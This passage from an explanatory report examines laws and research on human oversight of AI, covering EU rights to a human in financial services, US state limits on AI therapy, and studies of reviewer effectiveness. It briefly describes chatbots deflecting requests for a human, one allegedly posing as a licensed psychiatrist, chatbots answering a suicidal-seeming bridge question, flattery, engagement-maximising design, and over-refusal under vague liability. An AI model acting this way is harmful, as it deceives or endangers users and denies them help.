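None of these laws helps a customer who only wants to stop talking to a chatbot, but the EU has a specific right for this in financial services, which include banking, credit, insurance, personal pensions, investments and payments. The right comes from *Directive (EU) 2023/2673 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers contracts that consumers make at a distance, for example online.

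If the company uses online tools, the consumer has "a right to request and to obtain human intervention" before entering the contract, according to the Council of the EU's final text of the directive. The directive's introductory notes, which guide its interpretation, list chatbots, automated financial advice and interactive tools as examples of fully automated tools. The consumer can get this help during the company's business hours, and it must be free and in the same language as the information the company gives before the contract. A bank that describes its account in Polish therefore can't offer only an English-speaking employee.

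After the contract is concluded, the right applies only "in justified cases". The introductory notes suggest that these include a renewal, major difficulties for the consumer, or a need for further explanation of the terms, provided that the request doesn't unduly burden the company. A customer who can't work out whether her policy renews automatically probably has a good case, but wanting someone to talk to while checking a balance probably isn't enough.

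EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 19 December 2025 and apply it from 19 June 2026, so a consumer would normally rely on her country's version.

The right is part of a company's broader duty to explain a financial product well enough for the consumer to judge whether it suits her. The company has to prove that it gave adequate explanations, so a sensible bank would log when a customer asked for a person, when an employee joined, and what the employee explained.

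The right has a large exception. If another EU law on a specific financial service has its own rules on explanations, only those rules apply, unless that law provides otherwise. The introductory notes name the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance as examples. This is odd, because the directive is meant to cover tools such as automated investment advice, yet much of that advice may fall under the investment law instead. The right is likely to matter most for products without such rules, perhaps including the housing savings accounts that the notes mention elsewhere.

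#### Making the person hard to reach

A company can offer access to a human employee but make it hard to get. For example, a bank's chatbot might respond to each request for an employee by asking whether it can help instead, and the customer may give up after the third refusal.

The directive's separate rule against manipulative online design could apply. Countries must act against at least one of three practices, one of which is repeatedly asking consumers to make a choice they have already made. Whether the bank's chatbot breaks the law would then depend partly on which practices the country chose. The bank could simply avoid the problem by treating the first clear request for a human as final and showing the expected wait.

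#### Other kinds of service

EU consumers have weaker rights to reach a human outside financial services. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* reported in June 2025 that they had no cross-sector right to insist on a human when a business uses a chatbot, a gap that a European Commission review had also identified. National laws can differ, but EU law did not require an online shop to let a customer with a missing refund speak to a human agent. She may still have other remedies if the shop owes her the money, and the shop may want to offer an agent to keep her as a customer.

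### How expert, how fast, and before or after?

Even a person with a clear right to a human may not get a competent one in time. The laws leave much of this open:

| Law | Who the human must be | When the human must act |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, where software decides under the contract or consent exception | Someone acting for the company | After the decision, if the person asks |
| UK Act, where software decides alone | Someone acting for the company | After the decision, if the person asks |
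| California's SB 947 | A human who can corroborate the output | Before the employer uses the output to decide |
| Financial services directive | Someone who can explain the product in the right language | Before the contract, in business hours; later in justified cases |

None of these provisions requires the human to have a particular qualification. But if the bank employee who reads out the chatbot's refusal can't change it, the applicant has no real chance to contest the decision. A trained loan officer would be a safer choice, though the GDPR doesn't require one. The directive requires slightly more in practice, because an employee who doesn't understand the product can't give an adequate explanation.

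The deadlines are loose too. Article 22 sets no deadline, and the GDPR's general rule on requests gives a company a month to report what it has done, with extensions for difficult cases. By then, an applicant who needed a loan for a deposit may have lost the flat. UK ministers can make rules on how and when a company must provide the safeguards. Under the directive, a customer who asks for a person at 11 p.m. on a Friday could wait 58 hours if the bank reopens at 9 a.m. on Monday. That wait is tolerable if she is still choosing a savings account.

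The timing of the review matters because a review available only on request doesn't help people who don't ask for it. Suppose the lender's chatbot refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and one in five of those refused asks for a human. Even a perfect reviewer can correct only ten of the wrong refusals, since the other 40 never reach her. If an employee checked every refusal before it was sent and caught 60% of the errors, she would correct 30, but she would have to read 1,000 cases instead of 200.

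A company that prefers review on request can narrow this gap by making requests easy, for example with a button in the refusal message and a short explanation of what the applicant could correct. UK police forces that withhold the usual safeguards, for instance to protect an investigation, must reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement "as soon as reasonably practicable", even if the person doesn't ask.

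## When must the human be a licensed professional?

Most rights to reach a human don't specify what that human must know. California's AB 1609, a new law on customer service chatbots, is typical. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), it will apply from January 2027 to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a customer asks for a human agent during business hours, the company must try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment, but the agent could be a trainee.

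Licensing laws allow only licence holders to perform certain acts, such as diagnosing an illness or representing a client in court, however competent others may be. A company therefore has to ask whether its chatbot performs one of these acts itself or helps a licence holder perform it.

At the hypothetical clinic, an AI that tells a patient on warfarin whether he may take ibuprofen is arguably giving medical advice. If it instead drafts the same answer for a clinician who decides what to send, the clinician is giving the advice.

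Licensing laws can apply to chatbots without mentioning AI. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. A Quartz guide (2026) lists Pennsylvania and Texas as states that passed no law on AI therapy but pursued companies under decades-old licensing and consumer-protection rules. A false claim to hold a licence is fairly easy to prove from a transcript, but it is much harder to show that a chatbot's sympathetic reply amounts to treatment. Several states have now tried to define when it does.

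### What Illinois allows a therapist to delegate

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. It then limits what the professional may hand over to AI:

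| Task | May a licensed therapist use AI for it? |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and messages about logistics | Yes |
| Preparing therapy notes | Yes, with the client's written consent if AI is used on a recorded or transcribed session |
| Tracking progress in anonymised data | Yes, subject to the therapist's review |
| Recommendations and treatment plans | Only if the therapist reviews and approves them |
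| Independent therapeutic decisions | No |
| Therapeutic communication with clients | No |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | No |

The therapist remains fully responsible for whatever the AI produces in its permitted tasks. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent to AI, and a client who consents can withdraw later.

Review and approval make a difference only for recommendations and treatment plans. A therapist can ask an AI to propose a plan for a client with panic attacks, correct it and discuss it with the client herself, but she can't let the AI discuss it with him, even if she reads the whole conversation afterwards.

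The Act is less clear about whether a therapist may approve the AI's messages before they go out. She could argue that a draft is not a "direct" interaction with the client, because he sees nothing until she sends it. The Act gives this argument some support, since it classes drafting logistical messages as a task that does not involve communication, but only if the messages contain no therapeutic advice. Its definition of therapeutic communication also includes reassurance and empathy offered to someone in distress. The therapist could probably have an AI draft a treatment recommendation for her to approve, but running a whole supportive conversation this way would be legally risky.

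The ban on detecting mental states might make it illegal for an Illinois therapist to use alerts from a safety model to protect her client. Such a model, like the one that monitors Grow Therapy's coach, looks for suicidal thoughts and psychosis, which are mental states on any ordinary reading. The Act has no exception for emergencies or for alerts that a professional checks.

The list of licensed professionals also expressly excludes physicians. Read literally, this exclusion would bar psychiatrists from offering therapy, which lawmakers almost certainly didn't intend. They may have meant for the rules on medical practice to cover psychiatrists instead, but the text contains no explanation.

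The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A breathing exercise app can easily qualify for this exemption. A chatbot that calls itself a wellness companion but discusses a user's depression for an hour is harder to classify, because the exemption depends on what the product claims to offer, while the definition of therapy depends on the service's purpose.

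### How many states restrict AI therapy?

Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont have passed laws that limit what mental health professionals may leave to AI. Rhode Island's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the other five are already in force. All except Colorado's also prohibit companies from offering AI therapy without a professional.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) puts the count at seven by including Tennessee. But Tennessee's law only forbids presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. If that is enough to count, Nebraska probably belongs on the list too, because its law bars a chatbot service from claiming that it is designed to provide professional mental health care (Hooper Lundy, *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*). The count of six also leaves out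 Missouri's SB 1019, which includes a ban on therapy chatbots. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) lists that bill as sent to the governor.

Colorado's statute restricts what clinicians may do with AI and what companies may claim about it but, as National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* points out, it does not prohibit making a mental health chatbot available. Becker's also describes Colorado as prohibiting AI therapy chatbots, which is not quite accurate.

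The differences matter to a company that wants to rely on expert review, because the same review can be enough in one state and useless in another:

| State | AI drafts a treatment plan, professional approves it | AI talks with a client about her distress |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Allowed | Barred |
| Nevada | Probably barred | Barred |
| Colorado | Allowed | Allowed only if the professional takes part in real time |
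| Vermont | Allowed | Possibly allowed if the professional reviews and approves the service |

#### Nevada

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is the strictest of the four. It lets mental health professionals use AI only for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes. They must check any notes the AI produces for accuracy, and they may not use it in therapy even if they check its output.

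In Nevada, companies may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. This wording probably does not cover a general chatbot that a user asks to act as a therapist. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, many state laws do not cover general products like ChatGPT. Nevadans may therefore lose access to a therapy chatbot designed by psychologists while keeping access to general chatbots.

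#### Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) sets the most precise rule on timing. An AI may communicate therapeutically with a client only during a real-time interaction that also includes the professional. The law requires "active participation" and explicitly excludes reviewing a conversation afterwards.

This rules out asynchronous review for conversations, although a professional can still approve an AI's treatment plan later. Live monitoring might not be enough either, because a therapist who watches silently, as the physicians did in the Boston study of AMIE, might not be actively participating until she speaks.

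If the therapist has to take part throughout, the AI doesn't save any of the therapist's time. At 120 dollars an hour, that time costs 100 dollars for a 50-minute session, with or without the AI. A company could still argue that the AI makes the session better, but the company couldn't use it to let one therapist see more clients at once.

However, Colorado exempts many kinds of tools, including those for coaching, journaling and therapeutic homework, if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly state that they are no substitute for clinical care. A coaching tool that helps clients practise skills between sessions could well be exempt. The boundary will be hard to enforce, because whether a conversation about avoiding crowded trains counts as practice or treatment could depend on the user.

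For products outside the exemptions, Colorado also forbids advertising that implies a licensed professional endorses the AI's output. A company that advertises its chatbot as "therapist-approved" because a therapist reads some of its transcripts could break this rule.

#### Vermont, Maine and Rhode Island

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets a professional use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law, as long as she "reviews and approves any mental health services". The act doesn't specify whether she has to approve each message, or when she has to do so. A therapist could claim to comply by checking messages 15 minutes after they go out or by approving a course of treatment in advance, but a regulator might disagree in either case.

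Vermont does not require the professional to hold a licence. Its definition of a professional includes peer support providers and psychotherapists whom the state keeps on a roster but does not license. A company could therefore use a wider range of reviewers there than in Illinois.

Vermont also allows AI services that are part of a study approved by an ethics or privacy board. Illinois's Act has no such exception, so researchers repeating the Therabot trial would face much more legal doubt there than in Vermont. Colorado lets professionals help develop and test AI under an ethics board's oversight, provided nobody offers the system to consumers.

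Maine's governor signed *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 13 April 2026 (Maine Legislature, 2026). National Law Review groups Maine with Colorado because both let AI produce treatment plans that a clinician reviews and approves. Rhode Island's law is less clear. With limited exceptions, it bars therapists from using AI to "determine" recommendations or treatment plans, and it is debatable whether an AI determines a plan that a therapist can still change.

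### California's veto and New York's bill

California's SB 903 would have required a licensed professional to review and approve an AI's diagnoses, treatment plans, therapeutic decisions, emotion detection and triage. Holland & Knight report that it would also have barred AI from communicating directly with clients as a therapist unless the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the product. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026.

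In a message quoted by National Law Review, Newsom objected to the bill's breadth, and particularly to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". For example, if a practice uses a questionnaire to screen 500 people a month for depression and a clinician spends 90 seconds approving each result, the approvals take 12.5 hours and cost $1,500. That expense is much easier to justify if the AI decides who gets urgent help than if it only adds up the answers to a standard form.

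The bill's sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, plans to reintroduce it in the session that begins in December 2026. For now, SB 903 is not law, and California has no equivalent ban on therapy chatbots.

California adopted AB 1979, which covers health care generally from January 2027. Clinics will have to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. They may not let AI perform clinical functions reserved to licensed professionals, or let it direct unlicensed staff in performing them. Without this second rule, a clinic could have a receptionist read the AI's answer about ibuprofen aloud to the patient, which would put a human in the conversation without adding any medical judgment.

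New York's Senate bill S7263 would make a chatbot's owner liable for damages if the chatbot gave substantive advice that would be unauthorised practice of a licensed profession if a person gave it. The bill covers law and engineering as well as health professions, and telling users that they are talking to an AI would not remove the liability. S7263 is not in force. According to Quartz's July 2026 guide, New York lets therapy chatbots operate if they detect users at risk of self-harm and direct them to crisis help.

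If New York passed the bill, companies would have a strong reason to use licensed reviewers, since a message that a licensed professional had properly adopted as her own would be easier to defend. They would also have a reason to make their chatbots refuse more questions. "Substantive" advice is a vague category, and a company that can't tell where it begins may have its chatbot refuse even to explain a prescription label.

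### Utah's prescription trial

Utah is using licensed reviewers to test an AI that renews prescriptions. In January 2026, the state announced a trial with Doctronic, whose AI asks patients about their health and decides whether to renew their prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Utah agreed to relax the rules that normally require a licensed prescriber to make that decision.

Under the announced terms, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the AI can renew medicines in that class by itself, but passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic said that it had taken out malpractice insurance to cover the AI's decisions, and that the system would be held to the same standard of responsibility as a doctor. An injured patient can therefore claim against the company even if no doctor saw the case.

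A run of 250 cases is a useful test, though a modest one. If doctors found no harmful errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

with the usual 95% confidence. If the doctors noticed only 60% of errors, the upper bound would rise to about 2%, or 200 harmful renewals in every 10,000. A state could reduce this uncertainty by planting known errors among the first 250 cases, and by having doctors read a random sample after the AI starts to work alone.

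Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already chosen the medicine. They still carry risk because a patient's circumstances can change. A blood pressure drug that was safe last year may harm the baby if the patient has since become pregnant, so the AI has to ask about pregnancy.

Utah is also permissive, letting therapy chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI, National Law Review reports. *AI Use in Mental Health*, a 2025 summary by the law firm Manatt, adds that a company can defend itself against liability under the state's chatbot law by showing that it documented how it built the model and kept a detailed safety policy. Unlike Illinois, which regulates who conducts the therapy, Utah mainly regulates how the company runs the product.

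### When software becomes a medical device

State licensing laws govern who may practise, while federal device law governs which products a company may sell. The same question of whether software helps a professional or replaces her appears in both. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
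- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explained how it applies these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. In the 2022 version, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

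Suppose the clinic's software drafts "do not take ibuprofen" for the clinician and shows her the warfarin entry in the patient's record beside the relevant page of a drug interaction guide. She can check the reasoning without trusting the AI, so the software has a good chance of staying outside medical device law. If it shows only the conclusion and a confidence score, she has no reasoning to review. Adding the AI's own explanation may not help much.

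Software that sends the advice directly to the patient fails the third condition, even if it links to the same sources, because the patient isn't a health care professional. It may then be a device that needs FDA authorisation, though the agency chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products.

This part of device law depends on whether the professional *can* check the reasoning, not on whether she does. Software can satisfy the fourth condition and still mislead its users, as the faulty drafts misled most of the doctors in the Biro study.

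FDA authorisation doesn't by itself determine whether a licensed professional must be involved. Vermont lets a professional prescribe or recommend an authorised product. Colorado exempts products that the FDA has authorised to deliver behavioural health interventions, but only if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders. A chatbot that the FDA had authorised to treat depression would therefore not be exempt in Colorado.

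Lawyers work under a similar principle, although the software they use rarely has its own regulator. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that lawyers may use generative AI but remain responsible for the work. They must understand the tool's limits and check its output as carefully as the task requires, and managers must supervise how others in the firm use it. A lawyer who cites a case invented by AI in a court filing is responsible for the error. The opinion is advice on model rules, so the binding duty comes from each state's rules.

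### The case for requiring a licence

Supporters of requiring a licence argue that professionals can notice problems that a chatbot's fluent replies can hide. The Daily Herald describes a test in which researchers told chatbots that they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Several chatbots simply listed bridges. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said therapists do the opposite, because part of their job is to challenge unhealthy thoughts. The test dates from when only three states had laws on AI therapy, and newer models may recognise the danger. But Wright's point still has some force, because even a chatbot that recognises emergencies can flatter a client who needs to hear that he is wrong.

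An opinion piece in the Sun Journal supported Maine's bill on similar grounds, arguing that states license professions so that only trained and qualified people practise them. The premise is reasonable, but a licence certifies that a therapist can treat clients, not that she can find mistakes in an AI's transcripts, and licensing exams are unlikely to measure what share of those mistakes she would catch.

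Accountability is a stronger argument for requiring a licence. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which campaigned for the state's law, complained in *AI regulation in Nevada* about platforms that offered "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. A licensing board can suspend a therapist who approves harmful advice, so therapists have a personal reason to read the advice. Nevada, Colorado and Vermont all let boards discipline professionals who break the state's AI rules. A state can fine a software company, but the company has no therapist's licence for a board to suspend.

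Supporters also say that licensing gives clients recourse when things go wrong, but the new laws do little to compensate them. Illinois can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation and Nevada up to $15,000, but the money goes to the state. Vermont offers more because private parties can use the remedies in its consumer protection law. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many states had introduced bills in 2026 on liability for harm from AI tools, but that none had passed by publication.

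Requiring a licensed professional also risks making that person an easy target for blame. California's AB 2575 would have barred AI developers from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software broke the chain of responsibility for the harm. It would also have protected health workers from retaliation for using or rejecting an AI's advice. Newsom vetoed this bill too, partly because he thought the state's Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge such disputes. Colorado gives clinicians some protection, since its rules on advertising and AI products do not make them liable for defects that the developer or deployer caused.

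### The case against

Opponents argue that the rules deny people help they could otherwise get. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear rather than analysis* warns that Nevada may have prematurely cut residents off from a safe and effective form of treatment. Nobody has shown that therapy chatbots in general are safe or effective, and in the Therabot trial, staff checked every message. But a ban also makes that evidence harder to collect, especially in a state without a research exception.

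Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Padilla treats this shortage as a reason to protect people who turn to chatbots in desperation. His critics can use the same figure to argue that a licensed human is no alternative for someone who can't get an appointment.

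Health care organisations worry more about cost and losing tools they already use. In a letter published by the California Hospital Association, a coalition opposed SB 903 unless lawmakers amended it, and claimed that AI was already saving lives in the state. The coalition has an obvious interest in cheaper care, but its objection to an overly broad definition was sound, and Newsom made a similar one.

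Critics can also point out that licensed professionals benefit from rules that reserve work for them. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes the official announcement of the Illinois law, which listed "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers among the law's aims. EIN Presswire's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* reports that the sponsors of California's SB 903 included psychologists' and family therapists' associations and a health workers' union.

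Therapists have an interest in licence requirements, which is a good reason to ask why a rule requires a licence when a trained reviewer might do. They may still be right, since they are also the people most likely to see the damage that bad therapy does. Vermont was willing to include peer supporters, which suggests that a state can require a human to take responsibility without limiting that role to the most expensive professionals.

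As with slow review, the effect of a ban depends largely on whether users turn to a less supervised chatbot instead. Newsday reports that some therapy apps have blocked access in states with bans, while others are waiting for more legal clarity. Researchers could survey users of the blocked apps to find out where they went, and compare them with users of the same apps in states without a ban.

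## Does a good review process satisfy the law, and does compliance improve the product?

A company that has to involve a human can't choose its review process by results alone. It also has to know whether it owes oversight of a high-risk system, a human to anyone entitled to one, or a licensed professional for work that only professionals may do. A process that satisfies one of these duties can fail another:

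| Design | Oversight of a high-risk system | A person's right to a human | Work reserved for professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-send review | Can suffice, if the reviewer has the time and power to reject a message | Suffices in part: she can take part in a decision, but the user still can't talk to her | Can suffice where professionals may use AI drafts; fails where the law bars AI from the conversation |
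| Live monitoring | Can suffice, if she can step in before the harm occurs | Suffices in part: she can join a chat on request, but watching a decision is not taking part in it | Usually fails, because nobody approved the advice the user has just read |
| Escalation | Can suffice, if the flags are reliable and she can also stop unflagged chats | Can suffice if the right is to ask for a human; fails if a human must take part in every decision | Suffices in part: the AI has to stop before the reserved work begins |
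| Sampled review | Suffices in part: experts find recurring faults, but too late to stop a particular one | Fails, because nobody reads most people's cases | Fails, because most advice goes out without a professional's approval |

These results are typical, but a particular statute can be stricter or looser. The most surprising result may be that pre-send review does not satisfy the right to a human. If a bank customer asks for an employee and the bank has an employee approve each of the chatbot's replies, she is still talking to a chatbot. If she has a right to human intervention, the bank has to let the employee speak to her.

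For high-risk systems, the Spanish regulator AESIA goes further than the text of *Article 14*. In its guide, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many, and does not particularly recommend intervening afterwards. The guide isn't binding, but a company in Spain that relies on live monitoring or escalation should be ready to explain why.

### The clinic's chat in three versions

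If the clinic starts with a chat that gives only general information, such as what warfarin does and how to prepare for a blood test, probably none of the three duties applies. The clinic can then choose its review process by weighing cost against benefit, and sampled review with escalation on request would be a sensible start.

Keeping the chat within its limits is difficult. Any leaflet might include the general information that ibuprofen can raise the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, but a patient with a sore knee will ask whether they can take ibuprofen, and "Yes, you can" is advice to a particular patient. The clinic therefore needs a rule for passing personal questions to a clinician, and its reviewers should count how often the chat answers them anyway.

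In a second version, the chat asks about symptoms and sorts patients into "emergency", "same day" and "routine". All three duties may now apply, because the AI Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, a long wait could affect a patient seriously enough for the GDPR to apply, and local law may allow only professionals to make this judgment. If a nurse approved every result before the patient saw it, the clinic could satisfy all three duties, but a patient with chest pain might wait for approval behind 20 people with colds.

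The clinic could reduce this danger by having a nurse review only the routine results. Suppose 300 patients use the chat each day, and it classes 30 as emergencies, 90 as same-day cases and 180 as routine. The software could tell the 30 to call an ambulance immediately, in words that clinicians wrote in advance. The 90 will see a clinician within hours anyway. At 90 seconds each, a nurse could check the 180 routine results in four and a half hours. These deserve the most attention because a patient wrongly told to wait could die, which is far worse than losing an evening to an unnecessary hospital visit. Sending the other messages without review would still carry some legal risk, particularly if local law requires a professional to make every triage decision.

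In a third version, the AI talks with patients about their distress between therapy sessions, and whether expert review satisfies the law depends mainly on where the clinic is. Illinois bars the AI from this conversation, so a clinic there would break the law however carefully a therapist reviewed the AI's replies. Colorado requires the therapist to take part in the conversation as it happens, while in Vermont it might be enough for a therapist to review and approve the service.

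### Good review that fails, poor review that passes

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 treatment recommendations a month, 50 of them wrong, and the law requires a therapist to review and approve each one. The therapist has a little over eight hours a month for this.

A reviewer can spend 30 seconds on each recommendation and sign them all. If she catches 10% of the errors at that speed, she corrects five of the 50 and approves the other 45, and the next month will be much the same.

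Or she can spend five minutes on each of 100 recommendations, chosen at random after patients have received them. About five of these will be wrong, and she might recognise four. If she traces them to a fault that causes half of all the errors, and the company fixes it, the number of wrong recommendations falls from 50 a month to 25. But patients receive all 1,000 recommendations before she has approved any of them, so the company is breaking the law.

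Sampling works better in this example because the errors share a cause and the company acts on what the reviewer finds. If either condition fails, she does better by signing everything, because she stops five errors before they reach anyone. A company that wants both legal compliance and careful review has to pay for the reviewer's time, which is about 83 hours for 1,000 recommendations at five minutes each.

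Thirty seconds also probably doesn't count as reviewing a treatment plan. A regulator who saw the time log could reasonably conclude that she had only signed the plan. But until somebody looks at the log, the signatures seem to show full compliance.

Compliance can also improve a system without making it acceptable. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system Michigan used to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.

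After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding. The two error rates may not be strictly comparable, because staff may have reviewed different sorts of cases. But even if review did cut the error rate from 93% to 44%, a process in which 44 of every 100 fraud accusations are wrong is still indefensible.

### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

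He first claims that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. American judges frequently override risk scores to detain defendants who would otherwise be released, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations and training, which are supposed to make oversight meaningful, don't reliably help.

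In the second step, Green argues that having a person involved makes a flawed system seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no use if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. He also sees little evidence for trusting the score with a judge's oversight if the court didn't trust it without that oversight.

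The first step of Green's argument is too sweeping for conversational AI. Most of his evidence concerns risk scores and facial recognition, and it predates current chatbots. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved on the AI's results when they were better than the AI at the task. A clinician may be better placed than the AI if she can see that a patient takes warfarin and the AI lacks that information. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Green's, that nobody should assume a reviewer is effective without testing her in that particular job.

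*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points to another promising result, from a method called conformal prediction. The software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. It acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, decisions were more accurate when people had to choose from such a set.

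The triage chat could use this method because it has only three categories. If the clinic set the probability that the set contains the right category at 95%, a nurse would decide whenever the set contained more than one category, such as "routine" and "emergency". In up to 5% of cases, the set would not contain the right category. If it contained only "routine", no nurse would see the case. The clinic might make better decisions overall and still break a rule that requires a human to take part in each one.

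The second step of the argument is harder to answer. Green thinks even perfect reviewers could make an unjust system harder to oppose, because its owner could point to their work. For example, a company might design a therapy chatbot to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with any single message, and the company could advertise her approval.

### Who takes the blame

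When oversight fails, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. Within two weeks of the accident at Three Mile Island, a newspaper headline blamed it mainly on "human error". Elish notes that the plant's managers had ignored earlier problems with the type of filter that clogged that night. Workers had also followed instructions to cut corners when testing valves, which saved the managers time and money.

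Crootof and colleagues describe a more recent case, the 2017 collision between the American destroyer USS John McCain and another ship, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

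After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition match, all three companies behind the technology similarly blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The therapist who signs 1,000 recommendations at 30 seconds each could easily end up like these operators. If one harms a patient, both the clinic and the software company can point to her signature. Crootof and colleagues think that a person might legitimately be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The therapist lacks the time, so whoever decided that eight hours a month was enough bears much of the responsibility.

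Supporters of licensing reply that a professional who could lose her licence has a reason to read carefully, which is true if she has time. Green would not excuse reviewers completely either, but he would hold them less responsible when managers had no evidence that anyone could do the job.

Reviewers also seem to feel more responsible when they have a real choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. If clinicians react the same way, a clinic that gives them no real power over the messages may also make them feel less responsible for what it sends.

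### What the reviewer is there to do

A clinic can judge whether its reviewer is doing a good job only if it has decided what the job is. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human. At the clinic, they could look like this:

| Role | What the clinician would do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Change a wrong, unsuitable or biased reply |
| Resilience | Take over when the software fails |
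| Justificatory | Explain to a patient why he has to wait |
| Dignitary | Treat him as a person whose case deserves human attention |
| Accountability | Answer for the result |
| Stand-in | Be there so that the clinic can show it has done something about AI |
| Friction | Slow down a service that would otherwise act too fast |
| "Warm body" | Keep her job |
| Interface | Help patients use the software and understand its output |

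The powers a reviewer needs depend on her role. She must be able to change replies if her job is to correct them. If she has to justify a decision, she must understand the reasons for it but doesn't need the power to reverse it, and if she is there to take the blame, she only has to be present.

A human reviewer can have several roles, and those roles can conflict. Suppose the triage chat became more accurate than the nurses who check it. A clinic that cared only about accuracy might remove the nurses, while one that wanted every patient to have a human's attention would keep them and accept some extra mistakes. Either choice could be reasonable, but a clinic that keeps the nurses for the patients' dignity shouldn't claim they make the results more accurate.

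Laws often leave the human reviewer's role unclear. Crootof and colleagues found that the 2021 draft of the AI Act mixed corrective aims (catching errors) with dignitary ones (respecting the people affected), and the final *Article 14* still aims to protect "health, safety or fundamental rights". They also warn that professionals who want to protect their jobs may say they are worried about errors. If errors were the only concern, lawmakers could require better software instead of human oversight.

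The three law professors disagree about how useful humans and algorithms are, but agree that lawmakers too often respond to a weakness in software by just adding a person. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The lists leave out how working with a machine changes the person's job, for example by turning a clinician who writes advice into one who watches for rare mistakes.

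#### Four conditions for effective oversight

Where the aim is to reduce risk, Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer is effective if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change what happens. A stop button that doesn't work, or feedback that nobody considers, gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, the risk and the ways to reduce it. For the ibuprofen question, this includes the patient's medication list.
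- **Self-control:** she can decide what to do and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. If the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, this condition fails.
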